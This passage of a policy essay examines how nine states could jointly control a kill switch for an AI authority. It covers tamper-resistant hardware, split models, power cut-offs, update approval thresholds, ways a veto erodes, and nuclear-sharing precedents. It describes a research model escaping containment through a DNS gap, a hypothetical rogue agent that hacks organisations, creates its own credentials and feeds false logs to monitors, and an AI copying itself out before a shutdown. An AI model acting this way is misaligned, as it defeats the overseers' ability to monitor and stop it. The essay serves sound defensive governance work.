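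OpenAI had reason to want a better switch. In September 2026 one of its research models escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the DNS filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Halting a model is only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers containing research models in closed environments and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them.

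People take much longer to decide on a halt than the machines take to carry it out. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, a flagged process halts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Those 30 minutes are about fifty times as long as the halt itself. Nine governments might need six hours to collect their signatures, so they should care more about whether a device stops the machines at all than about whether it takes five seconds or 35, which would make little difference to them.

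OpenAI has advantages that the nine governments would lack. Its engineers write the software that runs the models, so they can put a permission check in front of every request. Its monitors can see what each job is doing, and its managers can order a halt without negotiating with anyone. If the switch breaks, staff can repair it in person.

A switch held by an outsider has to work even when the people who have the machines try to defeat it. Control Room blocks all requests when it breaks down, which protects against faults and intruders, but OpenAI could still rewrite the software so that it no longer checked for permission. The authority's engineers could do the same to a switch made only of software.

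Legislation alone still leaves officials dependent on the developer's staff and software to carry out a shutdown. That includes any shutdown ordered under the AI Kill Switch Act, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Guarantee processors and enclosures

States could constrain the authority's engineers more tightly by building the check into hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes doing this with a guarantee processor, which checks an AI chip's work against the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering.

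The guarantee processor has to be placed where the AI chip's workload cannot bypass it. A sensor beside the chip can report misuse, but the owner can disconnect it or feed it false data. The proposed remedy is an *interlock*, in which all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor or a data store it can read directly.

One convenient place to enforce a stop order is the network interface controller, which connects a chip to others across the data centre. Modern controllers can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second, and a data centre's owner can sometimes replace them with another manufacturer's. If a stop order made the controllers delete their encryption keys, a model spread over many servers would stop because its parts could no longer exchange data, but a model small enough to fit in one server might keep running.

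Enclosures come in two main kinds. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one permanently disables the chip before the intruder can reach the secrets inside. Some designs combine the two by deriving a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure disturbs these irregularities and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt important data or sign reports.

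Tamper-evident seals deter only people who want to stay undetected. They would not deter an authority that had openly turned against its members, so the nine states need enclosures that permanently disable a chip when someone tampers with it. But a false alarm would also disable the chip. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, an authority with 100,000 chips would lose a hundred of them. Stop orders should use a method that leaves the chips usable, because the states may want to restart the machines.

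Some of the parts exist. By April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating for physical protection under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, though someone had broken an older IBM one. It was unclear whether the new devices would withstand an attack by a government. Engineers had also built a prototype that monitors a chip's power use in detail. Nvidia had released an early version of a feature that helps prove what software its chips are running, but did not claim that the feature could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

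The full combination of an interlock inside an enclosure that fits an AI chip is still a proposal. AI chips give off a lot of heat, which the enclosure must let out without giving an intruder a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

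Petrie's 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches would build thousands of small *security blocks* into each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the whole chip by defeating a single lock. Each block can disable part of the chip's circuits. It generates a random number and waits for a signed licence containing that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

Manufacturers could make the blocks from standard circuit components. If defeating one block took an hour of laboratory work, defeating a chip with 5,000 blocks would take about seven months of nonstop work, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. But if all the blocks had the same design, one flaw might let an attacker defeat them all, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker do so without any laboratory work.

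The random numbers would also prevent the key-holders from signing licences in advance, and officials could hardly sign each one by hand. Every state would therefore need a device that signed automatically, and a reliable way to stop it.

### Components from rival blocs

States also have to trust whoever designs the lock. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the NSA of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Hidden flaws in physical protection may be even harder to find, because the methods for proving that an enclosure is sound are less mature than those for encryption.

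Rival governments could examine an existing design together or create a new one and justify each choice to the others. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, built to a common specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock down if their outputs differed. A bloc would gain nothing from hiding a loophole in its own processor, because the other bloc's processor would not share it. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the chip as long as the blocs did not collude.

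A device still has to compare the outputs, and both blocs must trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They expect the extra cost to be tolerable if security is cheap compared with the AI chip, and give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody has measured these figures. If they were right, duplicating the protection for $10 billion worth of chips would cost another $500 million.

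Two processors that must agree also give each bloc a veto. Either bloc could make its processor disagree on purpose and lock the chips. *Technical Options* mentions an alternative with three processors from different manufacturers and a majority vote. Suppose each processor, independently of the others, has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring a valid stop order and a 1 per cent chance of stopping without one:

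| Arrangement | Device ignores a valid order | Device stops without one |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1% | 1% |
| Two that must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three with a majority vote | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The majority vote does well on both counts, but it needs three suppliers that don't trust one another. If two of the three belonged to the same bloc, that bloc would control the chip.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They would not extend this to guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the ones it made and use it to restrict its rival's chips. The nine states could adapt the idea by having the governments most suspicious of the authority build the enclosures for its data centres.

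### Splitting the model

Instead of locking the chips, states could divide the AI model so that no single place has all of it. For example, they could encrypt the stored model and split the decryption key among the nine states. Five of them would have to cooperate to load the model, but once it was running, the computer would have a readable copy and could keep running it without them, so the states would control only restarts.

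For lasting control, each state could host part of the running model. AI models process data in layers, each passing its results to the next. If each of the nine states ran a ninth of the layers, any one of them could stop the model by switching off its part. If each hop between countries took a tenth of a second, this arrangement would add nearly a second to every *token*, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. That delay might be bearable for short reports, but the arrangement would also let each state copy its own layers and give every state a veto.

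*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Suppose one of the model's parameters is 7, and two states hold 12 and −5, which add up to 7. To multiply the parameter by 3, each state triples its own number, and the results, 36 and −15, add up to the right answer, 21. Other operations are harder, such as replacing every negative result with zero, which some models do. If each state did this to its own number, the total would be 36 instead of 21. The states must exchange disguised messages to get such steps right.

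Those messages take time. A model with 100 layers that needs ten exchanges per layer, each taking a tenth of a second between capitals, would take at least 100 seconds to produce one token and more than a day to produce a 1,000-token report. Putting all the machines in one building would make the exchanges much faster, but a single host could then seize every part.

Shamir's secret sharing can set how many states are needed to run the model. If any three of nine states can reconstruct a number, that number is encoded in a parabola, and each state holds one point on it. Multiplying two such numbers produces a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. The standard method therefore needs five states to run the model, and any five can stop it by refusing. However, any three states could collude to reconstruct the whole model and run it without the others.

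With *homomorphic encryption*, one computer works on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer, so the states don't need to exchange messages during the calculation. The authority could run its monitoring systems but could not read their conclusions until five states helped decrypt them. Calculating this way is often thousands of times slower, and even a thousandfold slowdown turns a day's work into nearly three years. For now, both methods suit small calculations much better than large AI models.

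### Cutting the electricity

If all the digital controls failed, governments might try to cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully today.

The study considers a moderately dangerous system on computers that investigators can identify. It sets aside civilisational emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing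 because the agent supplies false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

Cutting the power is the last of six measures that Colgan and colleagues arrange from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Measure | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The developer or the firm using the system monitors it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
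| They or the cloud provider disconnect it and cancel its credentials | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| The developer shuts down the model | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| The operator shuts down the data centre | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| The authorities make network companies disconnect it | They miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal powers |
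| The utility or the government cuts the electricity | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for a power shutdown, including the difficulty of finding the computers, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Backup power is designed to keep a data centre running through a blackout, and it also keeps it running when a government cuts the electricity supply. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

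Most of the obstacles to cutting the power are legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). The rules for the American grid have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then an AI agent running there might have copied itself elsewhere. OpenAI can halt a job on its own machines without a court order, in at most 35 seconds.

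Several measures could also fail together. The people in charge may be unwilling or unable to act, the controls may be compromised, or people may not agree in time that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening people and falsifying its monitoring. For the nine states, the 86 per cent estimate for stopping all five data centres is too optimistic, because a rogue system would attack several steps at once.

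The study covers only American law, and a treaty could remove some of these obstacles for the authority's data centres. It could authorise the power company in advance to disconnect a centre on receiving five valid signatures. Engineers could also connect the backup supply to the same stop device, and the states could test both during their regular drills. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it, and the same criticism would apply to a treaty that created nine keys but left the backup generators running.

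### Machines beyond the switch

Old chips have no embedded locks. *Technical Options* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would therefore take over between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding components to existing chips would be quicker, but owners could remove them more easily. Changing only the chips' firmware would be quicker still, but would rely on whatever physical protection the chips already had.

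Other chips may escape registration. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for secret ones. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is plausible for training, which takes huge numbers of chips, but much less so for copies, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

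A shutdown comes too late if the system can copy itself before the states have noticed the danger, signed the order and delivered it. Suppose the monitoring model takes up a terabyte. Sending out a copy at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, and the copy would be gone well before nine governments had signed the order. If hardware limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, sending the copy would take about three months. The licensing service may need a faster connection, but the monitoring systems mostly receive data and send short reports, so they could work within such a limit. The limit would not stop a copy carried out on a disk or one sent before the engineers installed it, and governments would have to find the computers running those copies to shut them down.

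## Keeping updates and redesign under the same keys

A stop device uses software to count signatures, and engineers will sometimes need to change that software to fix faults, replace worn-out parts or install better monitoring models. Machines usually accept new software only if it carries a signature made with an *update key*, which the manufacturer normally holds. Anyone with that key could take control of the device by installing a version that ignores the nine states' signatures.

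A data centre depends on many update keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that several components of a single AI chip typically run their own firmware. The states gain little by controlling updates to the stop device if a supplier can reprogram the network controller that has to carry out the order to stop.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on rules built into chips, lists two essential requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the chip's check without ruining the device, and decision-makers should have "maximum flexibility" to change the rules without new hardware. These goals conflict, because an update can remove a check that no intruder could break. Engineers could build the check into circuits that no update can change, but then nobody could repair a fault in it, and the authority could still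 move its work to machines without those circuits.

### Four ways around a veto

Suppose the founders let any four of the nine states switch off the authority's systems. The authority could evade this control in four ways without breaking any cryptography, and each could begin with a sensible request from an engineer.

*Changing the key list.* An update can replace the public keys in the stop device or raise the number of signatures it requires. Engineers may have a good reason for this, such as a lost key, a new member or a signature scheme that is no longer safe. An update can also weaken the signature rule by accident. The sample program in *Technical Options* ignores a second signature from the same signer. If a rewritten version left out that step, one state could sign four times and shut everything down.

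An update can weaken the stop order even if the keys and the threshold stay the same, the device still accepts the order, and the signature check still passes every test. After a drill that damaged some files, engineers might give the systems 48 hours to finish their current work before stopping. Later they might make every system restart automatically after an interruption, to protect against power cuts.

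*Moving to new hardware.* Suppose the authority replaces a fifth of its machines each year, and the stop device does not yet fit the latest model. Managers grant a temporary exemption to avoid delay. If nobody ends it, after five years the nine governments hold keys only to machines the authority has thrown away. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could similarly leave a chip agreement by gradually going back to making AI chips without guarantee processors. They expect other states would have time to react, and suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make the chips alone.

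*Moving the work elsewhere.* Staff could leave the machines untouched and rent commercial computers during a busy month, or let a national agency run a copy of the monitoring model. They might also store the list of suspended companies on the chips, so that the chips need not query the licensing service each time. A stop order would then halt all five data centres, but much of the enforcement would continue. Sky Mavis lost control of its fifth key after a similar temporary arrangement.

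Rules about signatures can catch changes to the key list or the stop program, because both require an update. They would miss new hardware or relocated work, which the authority could arrange through a purchase or a contract. The treaty would therefore have to list the authority's functions and forbid it to run any of them on a machine without a stop device unless the states approve.

### How many approvals an update needs

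Suppose m of the n states may switch a system off, and all m object to an update. The other n − m states can still approve it. To stop them from overriding the objectors, an update must need more than n − m approvals, which means at least:

n − m + 1

With nine states and a shutdown threshold of four, an update needs six approvals. If five were enough, five states could approve an update that raised the shutdown threshold from four to nine. The other four could have switched the system off before the update, but afterwards they would need all nine states to agree.

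An update can also shut the system down, for example by installing a program that does nothing, so the number of approvals it needs should be at least m as well. An update then needs as many signatures as replacing a key does, which is five if switching the system off takes five states, and seven if it takes three or seven. If the system runs on an expiring permission, m is the number of refusals that end the permission.

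Requiring six of the nine states to approve a security repair lets any four block it. A government whose companies exploit a flaw needs only three partners to keep it unrepaired. If three states are offline, any one of the other six can block the repair. Voting blocs make blocked repairs more likely. If four states always vote as a bloc and reject one repair in ten for political reasons, at least a tenth of all repairs fail.

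Any four of the five states that want the repair can switch the system off until the objectors give way, so they don't have to leave a dangerously flawed system running. But enforcement stops while the system is off, which may be what the objectors wanted.

The founders could instead require only five approvals and 30 days' notice. Four objectors could then switch the system off before the update took effect. Ordinary improvements would pass more easily, but any serious dispute over an update could end in a shutdown. Objectors would also have only 30 days to work out what the update did. Five approvals with notice therefore seem adequate unless an update can affect the switch, in which case it should need six approvals.

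*Technical Options* makes a similar distinction. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller majority. The hardware should enforce this difference. If the authority's staff decided which updates were minor, they could classify a change to the stop program as minor, perhaps without realising what it did. A separate stop device that ordinary updates cannot change would remove the need to rely on the staff's judgement.

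### Emergency patches

Some repairs are too urgent to wait for six states to approve them, so the treaty could let engineers install an emergency patch with approval from three, on condition that it expires after 14 days unless six ratify it. The machines should reject any emergency patch to the stop device, the key list, the clock or the update rules, because otherwise three states could quickly change how the switch works. The treaty should also limit repeated patches, since 26 in a row could keep a change in place for about a year without ratification.

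The designers also have to decide what happens when a patch expires. If the machine returns to the old version, the flaw comes back, and attackers will have had two weeks to find it by studying the patch. It would be safer for the machine to keep recording evidence but lose its power to act until the states agree on a repair.

An expiry date limits how long a patch runs, but it cannot undo what the patch does in that time. In one minute, a patch could send the keys to an outside computer or start a copy of the monitoring model there.

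### An upgrade that vanished after use

Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network built on the Ethereum blockchain, shows how much a brief upgrade can do. Its users rely on the rule that only the holder of an account's private key can move the money in it. According to Arbitrum (2025), members can upgrade the network by a vote followed by a waiting period, or a security council can upgrade it directly. Any nine of the council's twelve members can act.

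In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency service, and moved part of the proceeds to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council seized that money on 21 April:

1. It replaced the program that receives messages from Ethereum with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name.
2. It used this version to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thieves' account. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governing bodies can release the money.
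3. It restored the original program.

The council never had the thieves' key. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that all three steps took place in one indivisible transaction. The firm thinks that the council's power was part of the network's design but that users may not have known about it. Members who welcomed the rescue still asked the council to publish criteria for using the power. One pointed out that nothing limited the power to recovering stolen money.

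An expert who inspected the program on 20 April and again on 22 April would have found the same code both times. The nine states would therefore learn little about their own switch if they examined only its current software. They also need to know who can change that software and how fast.

A waiting period does not help if the people it restrains can shorten it. At Oasis, another cryptocurrency service, any four of twelve signers could change the programs that managed customers' assets. Smith, in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*, uses public transaction records to reconstruct what happened in February 2023. Four signers added an outsider to the group for less than two hours. In that time, the delay for changes was cut to zero, and replacement programs moved about $225 million in assets out of a customer's account. The original programs were then restored. The transfer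 recovered stolen assets, and Travers Smith reports that an English court had ordered it, but the code would have worked the same way for a dishonest purpose. Shortening a waiting period should therefore take as many approvals as changing the stop program, and the shorter period should take effect only after the old one has passed.

### Checking what the machines will run

Each government needs to know that the file it signs is the one its experts examined, and that the machines run only that file. Software engineers have separate tools for these two problems.

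The Update Framework, a public specification for securing software updates, describes how to handle the signatures. Every machine starts with a *root file*, which lists the keys that may approve updates and the number of signatures required. A new root file must meet the signature requirements of both the old file and the new one. If the nine states admitted a tenth and raised the number of approvals from six to seven, the change would need six signatures from the old nine and seven from the new ten. The old holders would have to consent, and the new group would have to show that enough of its keys worked. A machine that had been offline for years would catch up by checking each root file it had missed, in order.

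These checks prove who approved a file, but the specification treats the file's contents as "opaque". It describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" if thieves obtain enough root keys. The key-holders can also delegate approval of some files to other keys. This saves time with harmless files, but if the states delegated too much, the authority's staff could approve important changes alone.

Experts read *source code*, the text that programmers write, but machines run a file that a compiler produces from it. With *reproducible builds*, the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Each state can therefore compile the code itself and compare the result with the file it has been asked to sign. A match shows that nobody tampered with the file during or after compilation, unless every state used the same sabotaged compiler. The source code may still contain a flaw.

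The public log of orders could also record every software release. If the machines reject files that are not in the log, the authority cannot give one data centre a special version without leaving a public trace. But somebody still has to read the log, and the log cannot prove that no secret signatures exist. *Technical Options* suggests that proving a key-holder did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key.

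*Rollback protection* prevents the authority from reinstalling an old version with a weaker check. The machine stores the number of its latest version in secure memory and rejects any version with a lower number. If the states approve a bad update, they can return to the old code only by signing it again under a higher number. Another drawback, Aarne and Petrie point out, is that a state could delay a stricter update until everyone else had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

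The authority could also withhold a new version. Under The Update Framework, an automated service regularly signs a new statement of which version is current, and a machine that receives only expired statements reports a possible attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these statements, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat they address as quite narrow. The threat is much more serious for the nine states, because the authority may run the network that delivers the updates.

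Experts from each state still have to inspect the code and the equipment. Aarne and Petrie expect this to work better for software and chip logic than for physical defences. They mention three open-source security projects, OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, as promising examples. Inspectors could also pick machines at random and compare their software with the approved file. Nine independent teams would find more flaws than one shared team, but a skilled saboteur can make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake.

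### Approving an AI model

These tools prove much less about an AI model, which is a fairly short program plus billions of numbers set by training. The nine states can verify that a data centre runs exactly the numbers they approved, but their experts cannot reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do. Repeating the training would be very expensive and would at best confirm where the numbers came from.

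The states would have to rely heavily on tests. If a new monitoring model passed 10,000 tests without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model that read a million reports a day would make 300 serious errors a day. Even this upper limit assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both.

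A model's behaviour can also change without any new software. Staff can rewrite its instructions or connect it to another tool, and a model that keeps learning changes every day. The treaty has to define which of these changes count as updates. Requiring six signatures for every edit to the instructions would paralyse the monitoring systems, but if no signatures were needed, staff could instruct a model that flags suspects to suspend them instead.

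One reasonable approach is to divide changes by whether they affect what the model can do. Staff could edit its instructions freely as long as every edit was logged, but new tools, new connections and new models would need six approvals. The stop device itself should contain no AI model, so that experts can examine every line of the program the states depend on most.

### Rules about future rules

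Many disputes over updates would disappear if the first version of the software could rule out certain later versions. Aarne and Petrie discuss such "rules about future rules" for AI chips. If states knew that no later rule could target them, they might accept being outvoted rather than demand a veto.

Such a rule is hard to write in a form that a machine can apply. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. A limit on the electricity each chip may use would be the same for every state, but it would harm a state with older, less efficient chips. A machine cannot detect that harm by reading the limit, because the harm depends on who owns which chips.

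A rule that no update may weaken the off-switch is just as hard to enforce. A machine can easily check that a new version has the same nine keys and the same threshold, but it cannot check in general that a stop order will still stop everything, because no program can correctly predict the behaviour of every other program. Engineers can sometimes prove that a stop order will work if the program is small and written to make such a proof possible, which is another reason to keep the stop device simple.

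A *ratchet* is easier, because it lets the rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie consider one under which the rules for AI chips could only become more permissive. Designers could get nearly the same effect by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Owners would then never have to fear stricter rules. But governments couldn't tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, add new ways to enforce them, or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

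Aarne and Petrie can imagine such a ratchet working after a major AI incident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but not on how large it was. New chips would start with a ban on every computation above a moderate size, and governments would add exceptions as they learned which uses were safe. The ban could still become too weak, because better algorithms might make computations below the limit dangerous.

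The nine states would want ratchets that point the other way for the authority, so that its powers could shrink easily but grow only with broad consent. Some are easy to express in numbers. The list of machines under the switch could grow but never shrink, and the limit on outgoing data could fall but never rise.

But even simple numerical limits leave gaps. If the data limit applies to each cable, the authority can get around it by installing a second cable. If the number of signatures needed for a shutdown can fall but never rise, a frightened majority might lower it to two, and two friends of a violator could then switch off enforcement permanently. A ratchet makes both protections and mistakes permanent, so the founders should use it only where they are confident they will never want to reverse a change.

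### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

Control over updates can matter more than any hidden switch, as a March 2025 dispute over the F-35 showed. Many allied air forces fly this American stealth fighter. After the US abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also disable its allies' jets remotely.

The head of the Belgian armed forces said there was no indication that F-35s could be disabled remotely, and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its jets from outside. According to Fortune (2025), the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch." TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also found no evidence of one, but argued that the United States could ground the jets more slowly by withdrawing its support.

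The jets depend on that support for repairs, spare parts and data. Manufacturers seal many of the electronic components, and air forces have to send them to approved facilities for repair. An American-run computer network manages spare parts and loads the *mission data files*, which describe enemy air defences and help pilots avoid them. A unit in the United States programs and tests these files, and American policy forbids the allies that unit serves from testing them independently elsewhere. Without new files, a jet could still fly but would be easier to shoot down.

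Even with full support, American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 67 per cent in 2021. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) lists a lack of spare parts among the long-standing problems. An air force that lost its supplies would presumably do worse.

The United States has already cut off one customer, Turkey, which it expelled from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences. It also blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for. Israel negotiated the right to install its own software, work outside the American network and do its own major maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

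The authority could be in the same position as those air forces. If one country supplied the chips and firmware for the authority's five data centres, that country could gradually weaken the authority on its own, without using a key, which joint control is supposed to prevent. The founders could respond as Israel did, by securing the right to repair the equipment and modify its software, and by keeping a large stock of parts.

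The same stock of parts would help a rogue authority survive a boycott, perhaps for years. Even without such a stock, withholding supplies is too slow to replace a stop order. But it could help the states prevent a move to new hardware if chip suppliers agreed to sell the authority only machines with a stop device.

Dependence can also work against the states. If chips in their own data centres needed regular updates from the authority, the authority could delay updates to governments that criticised it. The states should therefore be able to get every approved update from several sources. This is safe because a machine can check an update's signatures no matter who delivers it.

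### Signs that a veto is disappearing

A government would probably not notice the moment when its veto stopped working. It could look for gradual changes instead:

| What to watch | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Approvals | Staff classify more updates as minor, or keep asking for emergency patches |
| Reviews | Updates get larger while experts get less time to examine them |
| Drills | Systems take longer to stop, or staff ask to leave some of them out |
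| Purchases | New machines arrive with a temporary exemption from the stop device |
| Workload | The authority makes more decisions than its five data centres can account for |
| Repairs | Only one company or government can still service the stop device |

The best way to detect functions that have moved elsewhere is to compare the authority's total workload with the work logged at its data centres. If the authority assesses 10,000 reports a week and the logs of the five data centres show only 7,000, other computers are handling 30 per cent of the work. Inspectors should ask where those computers are and who can switch them off.

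Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a government that waited for proof of bad intentions would probably act too late. The treaty could instead make every exemption expire after six months unless six states renewed it. The staff would then have to explain regularly why a machine still had no stop device. If exemptions lasted until a government objected, that government would first have to discover the machine and then persuade the others that it mattered.

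## Deciding who has custody: nuclear weapons shared between states

Each of the nine states would keep its key in its own capital, while the machines stayed in the authority's data centres. The states would have keys without custody, and the authority would have custody without keys. Governments have divided control of nuclear weapons in similar ways, with different results:

| Case | Who had the weapons | Who had the keys or codes | Who could veto a launch | What happened |
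|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain, 1959 to 1963 | British crews had the missiles; the United States owned the warheads | Each country had one key | Either country | Britain retired the missiles unused |
| NATO nuclear sharing, since the late 1950s | Allies have the aircraft; American troops keep the bombs | The United States | The United States; an ally only for its own aircraft | The arrangement continues |
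| Multilateral Force, proposed in the 1960s | Crews drawn from several allies | Never settled | The United States wanted a veto; the allies disagreed about it | Nobody built it |
| Soviet missiles in Ukraine after 1991 | Ukraine had the territory and later ran the bases; troops answering to Moscow kept the warheads | Moscow | Ukraine on paper, Moscow in practice | All the warheads went to Russia by 1996 |

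### Two keys for the Thor missiles

From 1959 to 1963, Britain had 60 American Thor missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads to the western Soviet Union. Royal Air Force crews operated them, but the warheads remained American property. A 1958 agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. The equipment also required both countries to take part, because a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

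Either government could therefore prevent a launch by doing nothing, though neither ever had to. Crews brought most of the missiles to readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but no launch order came. The Thors stood above ground and took about fifteen minutes to prepare, so a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Britain retired them in 1963.

Twenty years later, Britain decided not to ask for a second key. The United States was about to station cruise missiles there, and the two countries' leaders had long promised each other a joint decision before American forces used nuclear weapons from British bases. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, British ministers discussed in March 1983 whether to turn this "joint decision" into "joint control". They declined because asking for a key would imply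 that Britain "had lost confidence" in the Americans. Italy, which was to receive the same missiles, would also have wanted one.

Britain still had some practical influence. The crews planned to drive the missiles to firing areas outside their bases, and they would have needed the British authorities' cooperation to do so. A US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto", but the crews could also have fired from inside the bases.

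A government that asked for a key to the AI authority's machines after they had started running would face the same awkwardness, because it would seem to be accusing the staff. If the founding treaty gives every member a key, no government has to ask for one later.

### Consultation without a veto in NATO

In December 1957, NATO agreed that the United States would keep nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime. In nuclear sharing today, allies supply aircraft and crews. American troops guard the bombs, and the United States controls the codes for the locks that President Kennedy ordered in 1962. An allied pilot can't use a bomb unless the American president releases it. The ally can refuse to fly the mission, but it can't stop the United States from using American aircraft or submarines.

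Allies also wanted a say in those decisions. Most of them got consultation, which let them argue their case before someone else decided, rather than a veto, which would have let them block the decision. Under a 1971 agreement between Britain and West Germany, for example, the British prime minister had to "consult directly with" the German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement.

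NATO's Athens Guidelines of May 1962 set out when members could expect to be heard:

- If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- If it launched a large attack with conventional forces, the members expected to consult.
- If it committed some lesser aggression that conventional forces could not hold back, any decision to use nuclear weapons would require prior consultation.

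The allies thus had the strongest right to be consulted in the least drastic case. The guidelines also did not specify how consultation would work. Five months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States largely failed to consult its allies.

Some allies had doubts about having their own veto. West German officials thought that a slow decision could leave much of their country in ruins, and that giving several states a finger on the "safety catch" would make NATO's threat less credible. In the 1950s, some in the Danish government worried that if Danes knew their country had a say, they would press the government to oppose any use of nuclear weapons. A small state with a key to the AI authority could face similar pressure from its own voters and from other governments.

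Italy wanted more than consultation. Launching the American Jupiter missiles based there already required an Italian key as well as an American one, and Italy asked for the same arrangement for every nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, then agreed to Italy's request.

### A fleet with mixed crews

The Multilateral Force would also have given allies a share in custody. Under the main American plan, 25 surface ships would have carried eight Polaris nuclear missiles each. Each ship's crew would have come from at least three countries, so that no single government could easily seize the ship. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on a destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and the sailors worked together well enough.

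The governments could not agree on who would decide to fire. An American veto would have left the allies paying for missiles that they still could not use without Washington's approval, but if there were no veto, they might have drawn the United States into a nuclear war against its will.

The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested a compromise in 1963. All fifteen NATO members would decide by consensus in peacetime, but in war five of them would decide by majority vote. Three non-nuclear members could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which neither was likely to accept. In 1962, NATO's secretary general had proposed weighted voting or a smaller deciding group, and the United States had rejected both.

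France opposed the force, Britain proposed a rival plan, and the Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964. In December 1966, NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which members discuss nuclear policy in peacetime. The group had no substantive part in deciding what to do in a war.

Mixed staff could be useful in the AI authority's data centres, because an engineer who wanted to disconnect a stop device would have to hide the attempt from colleagues sent by other governments. But mixed crews could not solve the problem over which the Multilateral Force failed, and the nine states would still have to agree on how many of them could give an order.

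### Four states and one command system

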